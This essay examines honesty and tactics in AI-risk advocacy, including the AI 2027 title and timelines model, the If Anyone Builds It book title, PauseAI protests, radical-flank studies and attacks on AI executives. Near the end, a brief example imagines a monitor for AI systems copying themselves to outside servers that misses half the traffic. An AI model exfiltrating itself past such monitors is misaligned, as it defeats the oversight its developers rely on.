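When a critic worried about how the public would react in 2028 if nothing had happened, Lifland called the concern very reasonable. He said the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at launch, or taken the time to move the story to a later year. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the project, he said the name had led more people to fixate on the date than the team expected. He thought this was partly good, since many people came to believe that AI could arrive quickly, as the team had intended. Others took the year literally or were annoyed to find that it wasn't the median forecast.

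### The charge that the title spent credibility

A LessWrong commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, sharply criticized the title of AI 2027 despite being on the same side. He wrote that he had shaken his head at a title that was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". In his view, the title helped AI 2027 in the short term but hurt advocates who had been more careful. He added that he had been telling people for years to stop trading their dates for AGI like astrological signs.

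Kokotajlo was surprised. The team had interviewed the commenter early in the project and would probably have picked another title if he had complained before launch. The commenter accepted that keeping quiet might have been a mistake. Another participant doubted that the commenter had avoided dates himself, citing a bet about 2030 and a remark about children not living to see kindergarten.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, had warned in 2023 that advocates could lose credibility if the dangers they predicted came late. A late danger can be as bad as an early one, but until it arrives the people who warned of it look foolish, and officials may stop listening while they could still act. Researchers who never gave a date also lose credibility.

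One reply in the discussion was that the title hardly matters. If AI is changing the world dramatically by the end of 2027, nobody will mind that the date was off by a year, and if it isn't, the title "AI 2029" wouldn't have prevented the criticism. That holds for a choice between two dates, but a title with no date was also an option. The reply also doesn't address an outcome that now looks quite possible, in which 2027 ends with rapid and alarming progress but no superintelligence. An opponent could then put the title on a slide without the footnote, much as Stephen Schneider's critics left out the last sentence of his quotation.

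Habryka defended the date on grounds of honesty. He thought that people who believe AI is that close should say so loudly, so that others treat the matter as urgent and events can prove the prediction wrong. Nobody learns anything from a vague warning, because it can't be proven wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* made this argument on its front page, saying that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. This is a good argument for publishing dates but a weaker defense of this particular date, because a fair test would compare events with the whole spread of probabilities, and the title gave only one year from it.

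### The model behind the year

A title that names a year also suggests that someone has calculated it. The website supported that impression with five research supplements, one of which described a computer model of when AI would match the best human programmers. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized that model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and suspected that AI 2027 had spread because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous.

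The simpler version of the model starts from AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes 80 percent of the time. In early 2025 that was about 15 minutes. AI 2027 gave roughly 40 percent probability to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before (4.5 months, then about 4.1, then about 3.6, and so on). Infinitely many such doublings take a total of 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the horizon was at the start.

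The curve's forecast therefore barely depends on how good AI is today. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and its median date for superhuman coding was still 2035. As titotal acknowledged, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be useful over a short period, but AI 2027 had little evidence for choosing this one. It also treated the 10 percent figure as certain, although the result depends heavily on it.

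titotal's other main finding concerned a graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared online. It showed new AI systems landing close to a rising line, and Alexander had called the line AI 2027's prediction. No version of the model had produced it. The caption gave a 15 percent speedup per doubling where the model used 10. Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the model, apologized, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for this and other corrections. This seems a plainer fault than the title. Readers were judging the forecast by how well new data fit the line, and no footnote told them that the line came from somewhere else.

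Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected the larger conclusion. They thought that nobody had published a better model, that guesswork is unavoidable when data are so scarce, and that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. Their revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

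The dispute over the mathematics also showed that the choice of 2027 depended little on it. Kokotajlo had set the date from his own median, which he based on arguments about how AI agents improve with training and on a crude early version of the model. The later modeling mostly served as a check, though he said the team would have rewritten the story if the results had made 2027 implausible. Lifland estimated that the team put about 5 percent as much effort into the timelines model as into the story. One commenter reported that people outside AI research were extremely surprised by this because they had assumed that the model generated the story. If that assumption was common, many readers misunderstood the evidence for the year as well as its probability.

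### What stating uncertainty does to trust

Lifland considered adding a prominent warning that the forecast relied on intuitive guesses. He hesitated because he feared that readers outside the community would then dismiss work he thought informative, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning for the choice he had already made. One critic thought warnings would fail because the front page already had several, but the graphs, citations and long supplements gave readers a different impression. Another commenter doubted that most people can do anything with a small probability of disaster, and thought they round 10 percent down to "it won't happen" or up to "it will".

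Psychologists have tested part of Lifland's fear. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including a replication with a national sample and a field test on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact on a subject such as migration or global warming. Some saw the number alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

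The *AI 2027* footnote expressed its uncertainty with the words "somewhat longer" instead of numbers. In the experiments, phrases like this lowered trust, and this one is also less precise than "2028 for Kokotajlo, 2031 for Lifland" would have been.

These results don't apply straightforwardly to a forecast of the end of the world. An official migration figure describes something that has already happened, its range is narrow, and the reader has no reason to fear it. The researchers also measured trust among people who were already reading, whereas a title has to get people to start reading, which depends only partly on trust.

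Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) studied a question closer to the advocate's problem in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. In two preregistered experiments, British participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. When the subject was COVID-19 vaccines, people trusted the two messages equally, and their intentions to get vaccinated didn't differ. When it was nuclear power, they trusted the balanced message more, but those who read the persuasive message supported nuclear power more strongly afterward. An advocate who wants trust should therefore state her doubts, though this may lose her some immediate support. Lifland was probably wrong to fear that candor would make the work look useless, but the nuclear power result is some evidence for an author who suspects that a bold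 title wins more converts.

### What the attention was worth

The AI 2027 team reported that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and that 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Lifland told AXRP that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

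*AI 2027* also reached the White House. According to *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had "actually read the paper". The response argues that people have mostly taken the story as a warning about competition with China, and only secondarily as one about unsafe AI. Vance's interview gives this some support. When Douthat asked whether the government could call a halt if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not halt too. That reasoning leads to extinction in the story, so Vance perhaps didn't take from it the lesson its writers hoped to teach.

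Congressional staffers and journalists have also played the team's war game based on the scenario, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Their participation is weaker evidence of the title's effect, because the team ran about 25 of its 30-odd sessions before it published anything.

We don't know how much of this attention came from the title, because nobody released the same story under a different one. Kokotajlo's record of good forecasts and public break with OpenAI, Alexander's large readership, and the unusually good storytelling may all have contributed. One supporter on LessWrong thought that no other title would have drawn as much interest, while Lifland said only that the name helped focus people on timing. Critics can show that the date became the main subject of discussion, which was hard to avoid with a year in the title. Lifland was disappointed that few people wrote good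 alternative scenarios, and he wished that more of the serious criticism had dealt with the story and less with the timelines model.

### How the press treated the revised dates

In late 2025 the team released a new model with later dates, and newspapers reported it as a retreat. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories.

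In January 2026, AI Futures Project responded by listing errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median. For the invented forecaster above, that comparison would show a three-year delay, from 2027 to 2030, even though she hadn't changed her mind. Articles also attributed the default dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's more cautious assumptions.

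The forecasts had in fact changed. Between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. A reporter who takes the title as the starting point makes Kokotajlo's delay about a year longer than it was. The authors admitted that the mistake was easy to make, because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new modes very prominently. By then they had added a two-sentence note to the front page, dated 22 November 2025, which could have been there at publication in April. It says plainly that nobody knows when AGI will come and that 2027 had been the most likely year, with somewhat later medians.

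### Where the forecast stands in October 2026

The forecast dates have since moved back toward 2027. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated that events had progressed at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

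In AI 2027, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If events moved at 70 to 90 percent of that pace, AI would reach that milestone between about May 2027 and January 2028. This is simple arithmetic that assumes a constant pace, whereas the story depends on progress accelerating sharply once AI does the research. The forecasters are also assessing their own work, though they have published two revisions that lengthened their timelines as readily as the one that shortened them.

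It is too early to say which side was right, because 2027 hasn't begun. If the year passes without superintelligence, the authors can fairly say that they always thought this more likely than not, and the people who warned about the title can fairly reply that the public never heard that part. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, the title will have been wrong even though the forecast was remarkably good. Newspapers have already treated a revision as a retraction, which is some early support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning. The authors' revisions in 2026 are evidence against taking those headlines to mean that the danger had receded.

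### A title that its authors believe

Yudkowsky and Soares's title contains no year, so the passing of a date can't prove it wrong. It claims that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, and if that happened, nobody would be left to confirm it. Leaving out the year fits Yudkowsky's complaint about *AI 2027*, since he thinks we can know the outcome but not the date.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits a condition. The book's thesis covers only superintelligence built with something like current methods, and leaves room for someone to build it safely after a long period of better research. But Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not exaggerating for effect, and they mostly don't have doubts for the title to leave out. The title easily passes the ordinary test of sincerity, and does better on it than *AI 2027*.

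A sincere statement can still leave people with a false belief. A reader who sees the title in a bookshop learns what Yudkowsky and Soares think, but may also conclude that the evidence is strong enough to make anyone certain, or that people who study the subject agree, when many of them don't. Alfour's broad definition of a lie doesn't settle whether the title is a lie, because whether it makes readers more wrong depends on whether the thesis is true.

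Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and works on preventing AI takeover, reviewed the book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He called its first two parts the best explanation of the risk available to a general audience and its last part pretty bad. He wasn't persuaded of the thesis, thought the book left out crucial counterarguments, and disliked its recommendations, but he still hoped more people would read it. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, also takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, but he found the book disappointing. He thought it relied on a weak analogy with evolution and an unstated assumption that AI would make a sudden leap in ability, and that it treated any misalignment (an AI with goals its makers didn't intend) as catastrophic.

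The certainty in the title depends heavily on the assumption of a leap. If AI improves gradually, developers can find and fix safety methods that fail while systems are still too weak to kill anyone. If it leaps, they may not discover that a method fails until it fails on a system that kills them. Someone who expects the leap can reasonably be close to certain, but someone who expects gradual progress can accept most of the book's other arguments and still think people have a fair chance.

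Shlegeris recommends the book even though he rejects its thesis, probably because he is comparing what its readers believe afterward with what they believed before. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 30 percent and a typical reader starts at 2 percent. If the book moves her to 40 percent, she is much closer to the truth, even though the book argued for something near 100. If she believes the title and goes to 95, she is further from the truth than before. The first result seems more likely because most people discount what they read, but that is a guess about readers, and it would be a poor rule for authors. A writer who overstates a case because readers will discount it is no longer telling them what he thinks, though Yudkowsky and Soares aren't doing that.

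Raymond Arnold defended Yudkowsky and Soares in *The title is reasonable* (2025). He was annoyed that some critics seemed to think they had broken a norm of good group reasoning, which is a more serious charge than being mistaken. Arnold was less confident than they were, but he thought the title was probably true and that it was reasonable for people with their beliefs to put it on a cover. This seems right. Requiring people to sound less sure than they are would also mislead, and it would hide from outsiders that some of the people who have studied the danger longest are the most afraid. Readers can fairly ask the book to show where informed people disagree, as Shlegeris did when he complained about missing counterarguments.

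### A show of support on LessWrong

When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, posted a statement of support for it on LessWrong and invited others to join him. He wanted members to know how many of them supported the book, and to know that everyone else knew it too. He was also thinking of outsiders, who might look at the forum Yudkowsky founded to judge how seriously its members took his book. LessWrong's front page tends to fill with objections and fine points because those make the most interesting posts, and a journalist could mistake them for rejection of the book.

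That is a reasonable point, since a community that publishes only its disagreements misleads by omission. But the statement was imprecise. It called the book's thesis basically right, then described that thesis as a terrifyingly high chance, 15 percent or more, that superintelligence built in the next decade or two would kill everyone. Someone who thought humanity had an 85 percent chance of surviving could sign in good faith, but an outsider who counted the signatures under the book's name would suppose that the signers believed its title.

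Arnold had defended the title, but he objected to posts meant to change what is acceptable to say. When a post argues for a claim, readers can look for mistakes, and finding one helps everyone. When a post is meant to make a view respectable, signatures help and even accurate objections get in the way. Someone who thinks chapter three is weak then has to decide whether to mention it now. If she waits, the forum loses a correction, and nobody can tell her silence from agreement. People can form a mutual reputation alliance this way without intending to.

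His objection also has a drawback. ControlAI's early briefings suggest that people often keep quiet about extinction because they expect others to find it absurd, and open support can correct that expectation when another argument would not. A statement can do this with less damage if it reports people's beliefs in enough detail to be accurate. Shapira could have asked each supporter for a probability. Unlike a title, those answers would have shown readers both that many people on the forum were seriously afraid and that their estimates ranged from 15 percent to near certainty.

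## Protests and simple slogans

A protest sign has even less room for doubt than a book cover. On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office because the company was publishing the weights of its AI models. Anyone who downloads the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, can run a copy of the model, so the company can't take it back. Holly Elmore organized the protest, and Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, carried a sign that read "Careful Now". He wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign.

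Elmore's message was that Meta shouldn't share its weights. She had thought this was simple and clear, and she gave people places to read the full argument, but the amount of confusion astonished her. Some people disliked the activist tone, and others found the message too technical. Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly believing that foreign companies couldn't build models as powerful as Meta's. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023), LessWrong member jacobjacob brought Elmore and Miles together to discuss whether such protests were a good idea.

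### What a sign may leave out

Elmore thought a protest sign could leave out how a policy would work, how long it would last and how sure the person holding the sign was, since people rarely qualify every statement in ordinary speech. In her view, someone who sees "Pause AI" comes away with the broader ideas that AI is dangerous and that people can do something about it, not with a detailed policy. She would also leave out AI's benefits. She wanted people to have accurate ideas, but she could tell them only so much, so she put the warning first.

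Miles was stricter. It felt "almost dishonest" to him to shout for a policy if he thought it had a 20 percent chance of making things worse. He also wanted campaigners to leave out complaints that would apply to any new technology. Most technology gives people more of what they want, he said, but AGI might get what it wants instead. If campaigners make three arguments, opponents can answer the weakest one and seem to have won.

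The moderator suggested that a slogan had room for the words "but not sure". Elmore thought this was a terrible idea. "Pause Frontier AI" or "Pause God-like AI" does seem a better use of the space, because people can see which systems the protester wants to stop. But when Elmore heard the objection that "Pause AI" could sound like a demand to stop developing and deploying even harmless systems, she answered that she thought she did mean development and deployment. "Pause AI" was therefore a fair statement of her view, though it would be less accurate for a protester who wanted to stop only the most powerful systems.

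Elmore also mentioned a co-organizer of her next protest who was more confident that advocating a pause was good than that a pause itself was good. That position is harder to defend than anything she said about her own signs. A passerby who sees a man holding a "Pause AI" sign assumes that he wants a pause, and would probably feel tricked to learn that he mainly wanted to shift the debate. Miles, by contrast, was convinced that pausing would be better than not pausing, but not that campaigning for a pause would help, so he could have carried the sign honestly while thinking it unwise to do so.

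Short demands also attract people who want different things. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reports that the organizers couldn't find anyone to argue for the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's open letter. People had signed the letter to show support for various other positions. A minister who counted the signatures would have learned that many people were worried, but not what they wanted him to do.

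Protesters can make more exact demands. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. They wanted company heads to commit to a pause if everyone else paused too. Transformer argued that such hedged demands limit how many people will join. That may be true, but the low turnout is weak evidence for it, since Elmore's blunter protests have often been very small too. She has said that people who truly understand the issue tend not to like protesting, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025).

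### Elmore's case for soldiers

A year after the Meta protest, Elmore wrote *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything* (2024) in response to the people who wouldn't join her. Some of them thought the AI industry might destroy the world, yet were terrified of being photographed next to an "unnuanced" sign. They often explained this by citing Galef's distinction between scouts and soldiers and saying they wanted to remain scouts.

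Elmore began with the metaphor of scouts and soldiers. An army needs scouts because a good plan requires accurate information, but the plan achieves nothing unless soldiers carry it out. A scout also has to do more than observe, because if her commanding officer ignores what she saw, she has to fight to make him listen.

She then argued that action requires commitment. She wrote that people in a protest do the job of the insecticide-treated bednets that charities hand out to prevent malaria. A net would protect nobody if it could hesitate over its own small risks, so she thought people should work through the possible harms beforehand and then act without holding back.

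One person can also do these jobs at different times. Elmore said she had designed PauseAI's American campaigns as a scout, planned protests as an officer and attended them as a soldier. She thought that doing all three had made her understanding of the world more accurate. She also argued that some actions don't require a highly accurate understanding. She considered it close to obvious that people should ask for more time to do safety research and write regulations.

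The first step in Elmore's argument is hard to dispute, but it supports less than she wants. As one commenter pointed out, people can use information for things other than persuasion. A researcher, for example, can use it to build a test for dangerous abilities. The comparison with bednets is weaker still, because protesting can distort the protester's own beliefs and mislead other people, which a bednet can't do. Her argument therefore depends on her last two claims, that the demand is simple and that people can switch roles without damage.

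### Whether a pause is a simple demand

The commenter taoburga replied that many of Elmore's critics had done their own scouting and reached a different conclusion. They feared that a pause could let China take the lead, drive companies to countries with weaker governments, or turn AI into a partisan subject before the risks were clear. A pause could also create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power not yet used for training. If chips keep improving while training stops, companies can make a sudden leap in capability when the pause ends, and safety researchers have less time to study each step.

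These objections weaken Elmore's claim that a rough map is enough. A six-month pause in one country, with chip production continuing, could produce an overhang, while a long international pause that also limited chips might not. "Pause AI" describes both policies, and the difference between them may decide whether the demand makes people safer. Elmore had told Miles that most conceivable versions of a pause would be good. That position is defensible, but she needs a more detailed map to defend it, even if the slogan leaves out the detail.

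taoburga also wrote that a badly conducted fight can be worse than no fight. This seems right in politics, where a clumsy campaign can turn undecided people into opponents. On the other hand, not every critic had reasons this careful. Elmore reported that potential protesters feared looking "cringe", and some commenters recognized the feeling in themselves. Michael Dickens wrote that footage of a PauseAI protest had made him cringe and that he would hate taking part, yet he thought such protests were among the most valuable things anyone could do about AI.

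### Whether persuading others changes the persuader

Miles compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a clean room, where a speck of dust can ruin the work, and political argument to mud wrestling. He thought political argument might be just as valuable a skill, but he doubted that one person could do both. A campaigner might choose a phrase because it persuades, forget why she chose it, and come to believe it. She might also express more confidence than she has and later come to feel it. Miles had noticed such habits in himself, though his job was only to explain things in public.

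Elmore thought this fear was excessive. She compared it to scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that she had struggled with, in which people dread doing something immoral. She also rejected the idea that protesting was the easy or enjoyable option. Her own community had resisted her, supporters of freely published AI models had been nasty to her, and people who wouldn't run a protest themselves kept sending her advice about it.

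Neither Miles nor Elmore had data, but in a 2022 paper the economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele tested something close to Miles's worry. They studied international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random. Debaters came to think the facts favored their assigned side, and an hour of exchanging arguments didn't remove the effect, though it was smaller than in laboratory experiments. This supports Miles's claim that arguing for a position shifts private beliefs, even among people who know they were assigned it by chance. It doesn't support the stronger fear, which Elmore was mocking, that one protest ruins a person's judgment for life. However, full-time campaigners argue for the same side for years, and nobody has measured how much that shifts their beliefs.

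Elmore reports that she feels unharmed, but this can't settle the question, because someone whose beliefs had drifted would probably say the same. A campaigner publicly dropping a claim that helps her cause would be better evidence.

### What advocacy does to a community's culture

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Richard Ngo of OpenAI worried about the movement as a whole. In one of two futures he imagined for it, AI safety attracts the best young researchers because its members know the most about the newest AI systems. When the public demands regulation, those researchers can staff the agencies that write and enforce it.

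In the other, AI safety comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people but alienates the experts it needs. Members exaggerate the dangers of existing systems to win support and treat despair as proof of seriousness. They also block useful research because it might make AI companies look safe, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. Ngo said people in an AI safety space had already called a friend of his in machine learning "worse than Hitler", and that some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it made them feel complicit.

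Ngo admitted that he had caricatured both futures. He was asking people to think about how advocating a pause would affect the community, not to stop advocating one. One commenter reversed the details he had chosen, which showed how much the argument depended on them. In the commenter's version, technical researchers might make steady progress that comes too late, or draw more talent into building AI, while a mass movement might win national laws and enormous sums for safety, as environmentalists did for clean energy. The commenter had also seen no evidence that Elmore exaggerated risks.

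This reply is fair about the outcomes, but Ngo was also concerned with how members think. He argued that money could speed up clean energy more easily than AI safety research, where progress is harder to measure and good ideas are scarcer than funds. If that is right, losing curious researchers would hurt AI safety more than it hurt environmentalism. His anecdotes show that the hostility exists, but not that protests caused it.

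By 2026 some people were making the opposite complaint, that the community's careful habits were losing the public's attention. An EA Forum commenter counted nine AI safety emails in one week, averaging 2,699 words. One email strongly recommended a six-hour podcast. The commenter admired the writing but thought most people would give the subject only a few minutes. In the commenter's view, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had caught the public's interest, and AI safety people then wasted it by explaining that matters weren't so simple. The commenter thought they should have joined in saying that everyone would probably die, and added the qualifications once people were listening.

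The complaint about length is reasonable, and advocates can act on it without misleading anyone. Anyone who thinks extinction is unlikely would have to lie to follow the rest of the advice. The qualifications may also be hard to add later. For example, newspapers reported *AI 2027*'s revised dates as a retreat.

### Whether disruptive protest helps moderate groups

A movement might put up with crude slogans and unpopular tactics if they helped its more careful members. Sociologists call it a positive radical flank effect when an extreme group makes a moderate one look reasonable by comparison. But an extreme group might also disgrace everyone associated with it.

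Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a moderate group whose description was always the same. The researchers varied whether the first group used radical tactics and, separately, whether it had radical demands.

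The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants. Its radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks with blood and sometimes advocating violence, and its radical demand was that people stop eating animals. The climate experiment had 1,656 participants, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. Activists with radical tactics damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars, and those with radical demands wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year.

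People liked a group less when it used radical tactics, but those tactics helped the moderate group. Support for the moderate climate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to sign its petitions or attend its events rose from 48.9 to 53.1. Support for the moderate animal rights group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Both increases in support were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

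That last result matters for AI because PauseAI makes a radical demand but forbids its members to break the law. The experiments don't support the argument, which campaigners sometimes make, that asking for a pause makes mandatory testing look modest. However, Simpson and colleagues measured attitudes to groups more directly than they measured which policies people consider reasonable. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, is closer to the kind of group that produced the effect.

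A British campaign provided a test outside the laboratory. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after, and published the results in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) by Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protests and so has an interest in the result. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the survey had no comparison group, because the whole country could see the news, and the annual UN climate summit took place in the same month. People who followed the news closely may have noticed both the protests and the summit.

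Other researchers have found less encouraging results. In the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, extreme protests lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. They didn't help a moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists' image but not support for the wider movement. Extreme tactics therefore hurt the activists who used them in both sets of results, but hurt their cause only in the preprint.

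Just Stop Oil also shows that people can recognise a short slogan without knowing the demand behind it. The group wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, a narrower demand than its name suggests. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports a July 2023 survey of 250 people. In it, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample wasn't nationally representative, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

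Newspapers were part of the reason. Only about 14 percent of articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licenses. The sympathetic *Guardian* stated the demand clearly in 19 of 27 articles in April 2022, but even it did so in only 2 of 34 in June 2023. Elmore had told Miles that a less specific statement can still be true and clear. It can, but reporters and opponents may supply their own details if a protester leaves them out. Berglund and colleagues found no sign that the group had turned the public against climate policy, and they thought it had made licensing a more prominent issue.

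All this evidence comes from other causes, and AI differs in ways that could change the result. Climate change already worried most British people, and Friends of the Earth had existed for half a century. Few people could name a moderate AI safety group, so the public may judge the whole field by the first protest it sees. Buck Shlegeris uses "moderates" to describe people who seek changes that AI companies could make easily. Many of them need the trust of executives and officials more than the public's trust.

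Participants in the 2022 experiments read about both groups within minutes of each other, and Simpson and colleagues warn that a longer gap could weaken the contrast. They add that opponents could reverse the effect by convincing people that the two groups are one. Grant Shapps, the British energy secretary, tried this when he called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, fears that protesters will similarly damage reasonable AI safety organizations by association.

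### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Transformer's account, published within days while details were still emerging, does not establish that the activist had planned an attack or that Stop AI had approved one.

Between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and he had written online about existential risk from AI. Within two days, police arrested two people for shooting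 at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to him, and police released them while the investigation continued.

The suspect's known link to a campaign group is weak. He reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's public Discord server, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Posting on a public server doesn't make someone a member, and the messages are not evidence that PauseAI encouraged or knew of an attack. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", along with all violence, intimidation and harassment.

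People disagree about whether alarming rhetoric contributes to violence. Those who think it does argue that someone who believes a few companies are about to kill everyone may decide that burning down an executive's house is the lesser evil. The Center for AI Safety has treated language as a danger. A little over two weeks after it hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement, clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The center parted ways with him, and he said he regretted the words.

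Transformer instead suggested that the cause was AI safety advocates raising the alarm before they had built a broad movement through which frightened people could act. It noted that climate campaigners have warned of a threat to civilization for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, which is some evidence that frightening messages alone don't reliably produce violence. But climate campaigners usually describe harm that builds over decades, whereas some AI campaigners expect everyone to die within years, so a desperate person has less reason to wait for an election.

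The same article contains evidence against its explanation. People inside AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many of those who celebrated it online were outsiders, the kind of people a broader movement would recruit. Organizing might give their anger a peaceful outlet, or it might bring in more people who approve of violence. A single case, whose suspect had not been convicted when the article appeared, is too little evidence to tell which effect is larger.

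Advocates who expect extinction can't honestly act calmer than they feel, but they can reject violence as plainly as they describe the danger. In her conversation with Miles, Elmore said people should hold to a firm rule against violence because they will always be tempted to reason their way into it, and because it would backfire.

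## Holding back criticism of AI companies to keep influence with them

Elmore criticized Meta on the street outside its office. Other people try to change AI companies by talking to their staff in private. This is one form of the inside game, seeking influence through private work with officials or companies, as opposed to the outside game of public pressure. People who play the inside game have a reason to keep their criticism quiet, and sometimes to wish that others would too.

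According to Habryka, Conjecture once asked LessWrong to delete other people's critical comments on a post about common misconceptions of OpenAI for this reason. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka reproduced an email he had sent to Yudkowsky on 2 April 2023, in which he wrote that Gabriel Alfour had told LessWrong that people shouldn't criticize OpenAI in public like this because it made diplomacy much harder. When a member of the LessWrong team answered that the site doesn't delete that kind of criticism, Alfour pressed Habryka directly. Habryka also recalled Conjecture assuring him that its private efforts with the AI companies were going very well.

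This is one person's account. Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, had heard a somewhat different story from people there, though she didn't say how it differed. She still took the episode as a sign that Conjecture did whatever seemed tactically useful. In her experience the company mostly favored public pressure, and Alfour and Leahy later accused others of lying by keeping quiet.

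If Habryka's account is right, the request went further than the silence of policy staff in Washington, who withheld only their own opinions. Someone deciding whether to take a job at OpenAI might have read the thread and concluded that hardly anyone had objections. She wouldn't have known to allow for the missing comments. Conjecture would have kept its good relations while leaving her with worse information for her decision.

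### The advantage of an audience that knows the subject

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (August 2025), Buck Shlegeris argues that working with AI companies can improve a person's judgment. He contrasts "moderates" like himself, who seek changes that are easy for the companies to make, with "radicals", who campaign for demanding restrictions. He agrees with the common complaint that moderates can become too friendly toward the companies, but thinks they have a large advantage in whom they talk to.

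Suppose an advocate claims that a company could cheaply monitor its AI systems for attempts to copy themselves to outside computers. An engineer who runs the company's servers can tell her that the monitor would miss half the traffic. She then has to fix the proposal or drop it. If she made the same claim to a crowd or a senator, probably nobody would notice the mistake.

Shlegeris said that company staff judge him harshly if he bluffs, and that they often teach him something that changes his mind. He said he can add caveats without losing his listeners, and he needn't seek attention or ally himself with activists he disagrees with. In his view, radicals spend most of their time working out what will grab the attention of people who know little about AI. Many radicals struck him as sloppy and disconnected from reality. He found it bizarre that members of LessWrong, who know the dangers of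 activism so well, had paid little attention to those dangers while becoming activists.

He acknowledged that having better conditions for thinking doesn't show that moderates have the right strategy, and he called his own categories "probably kind of dumb/misleading". He also advises companies from outside and believes that working inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgment.

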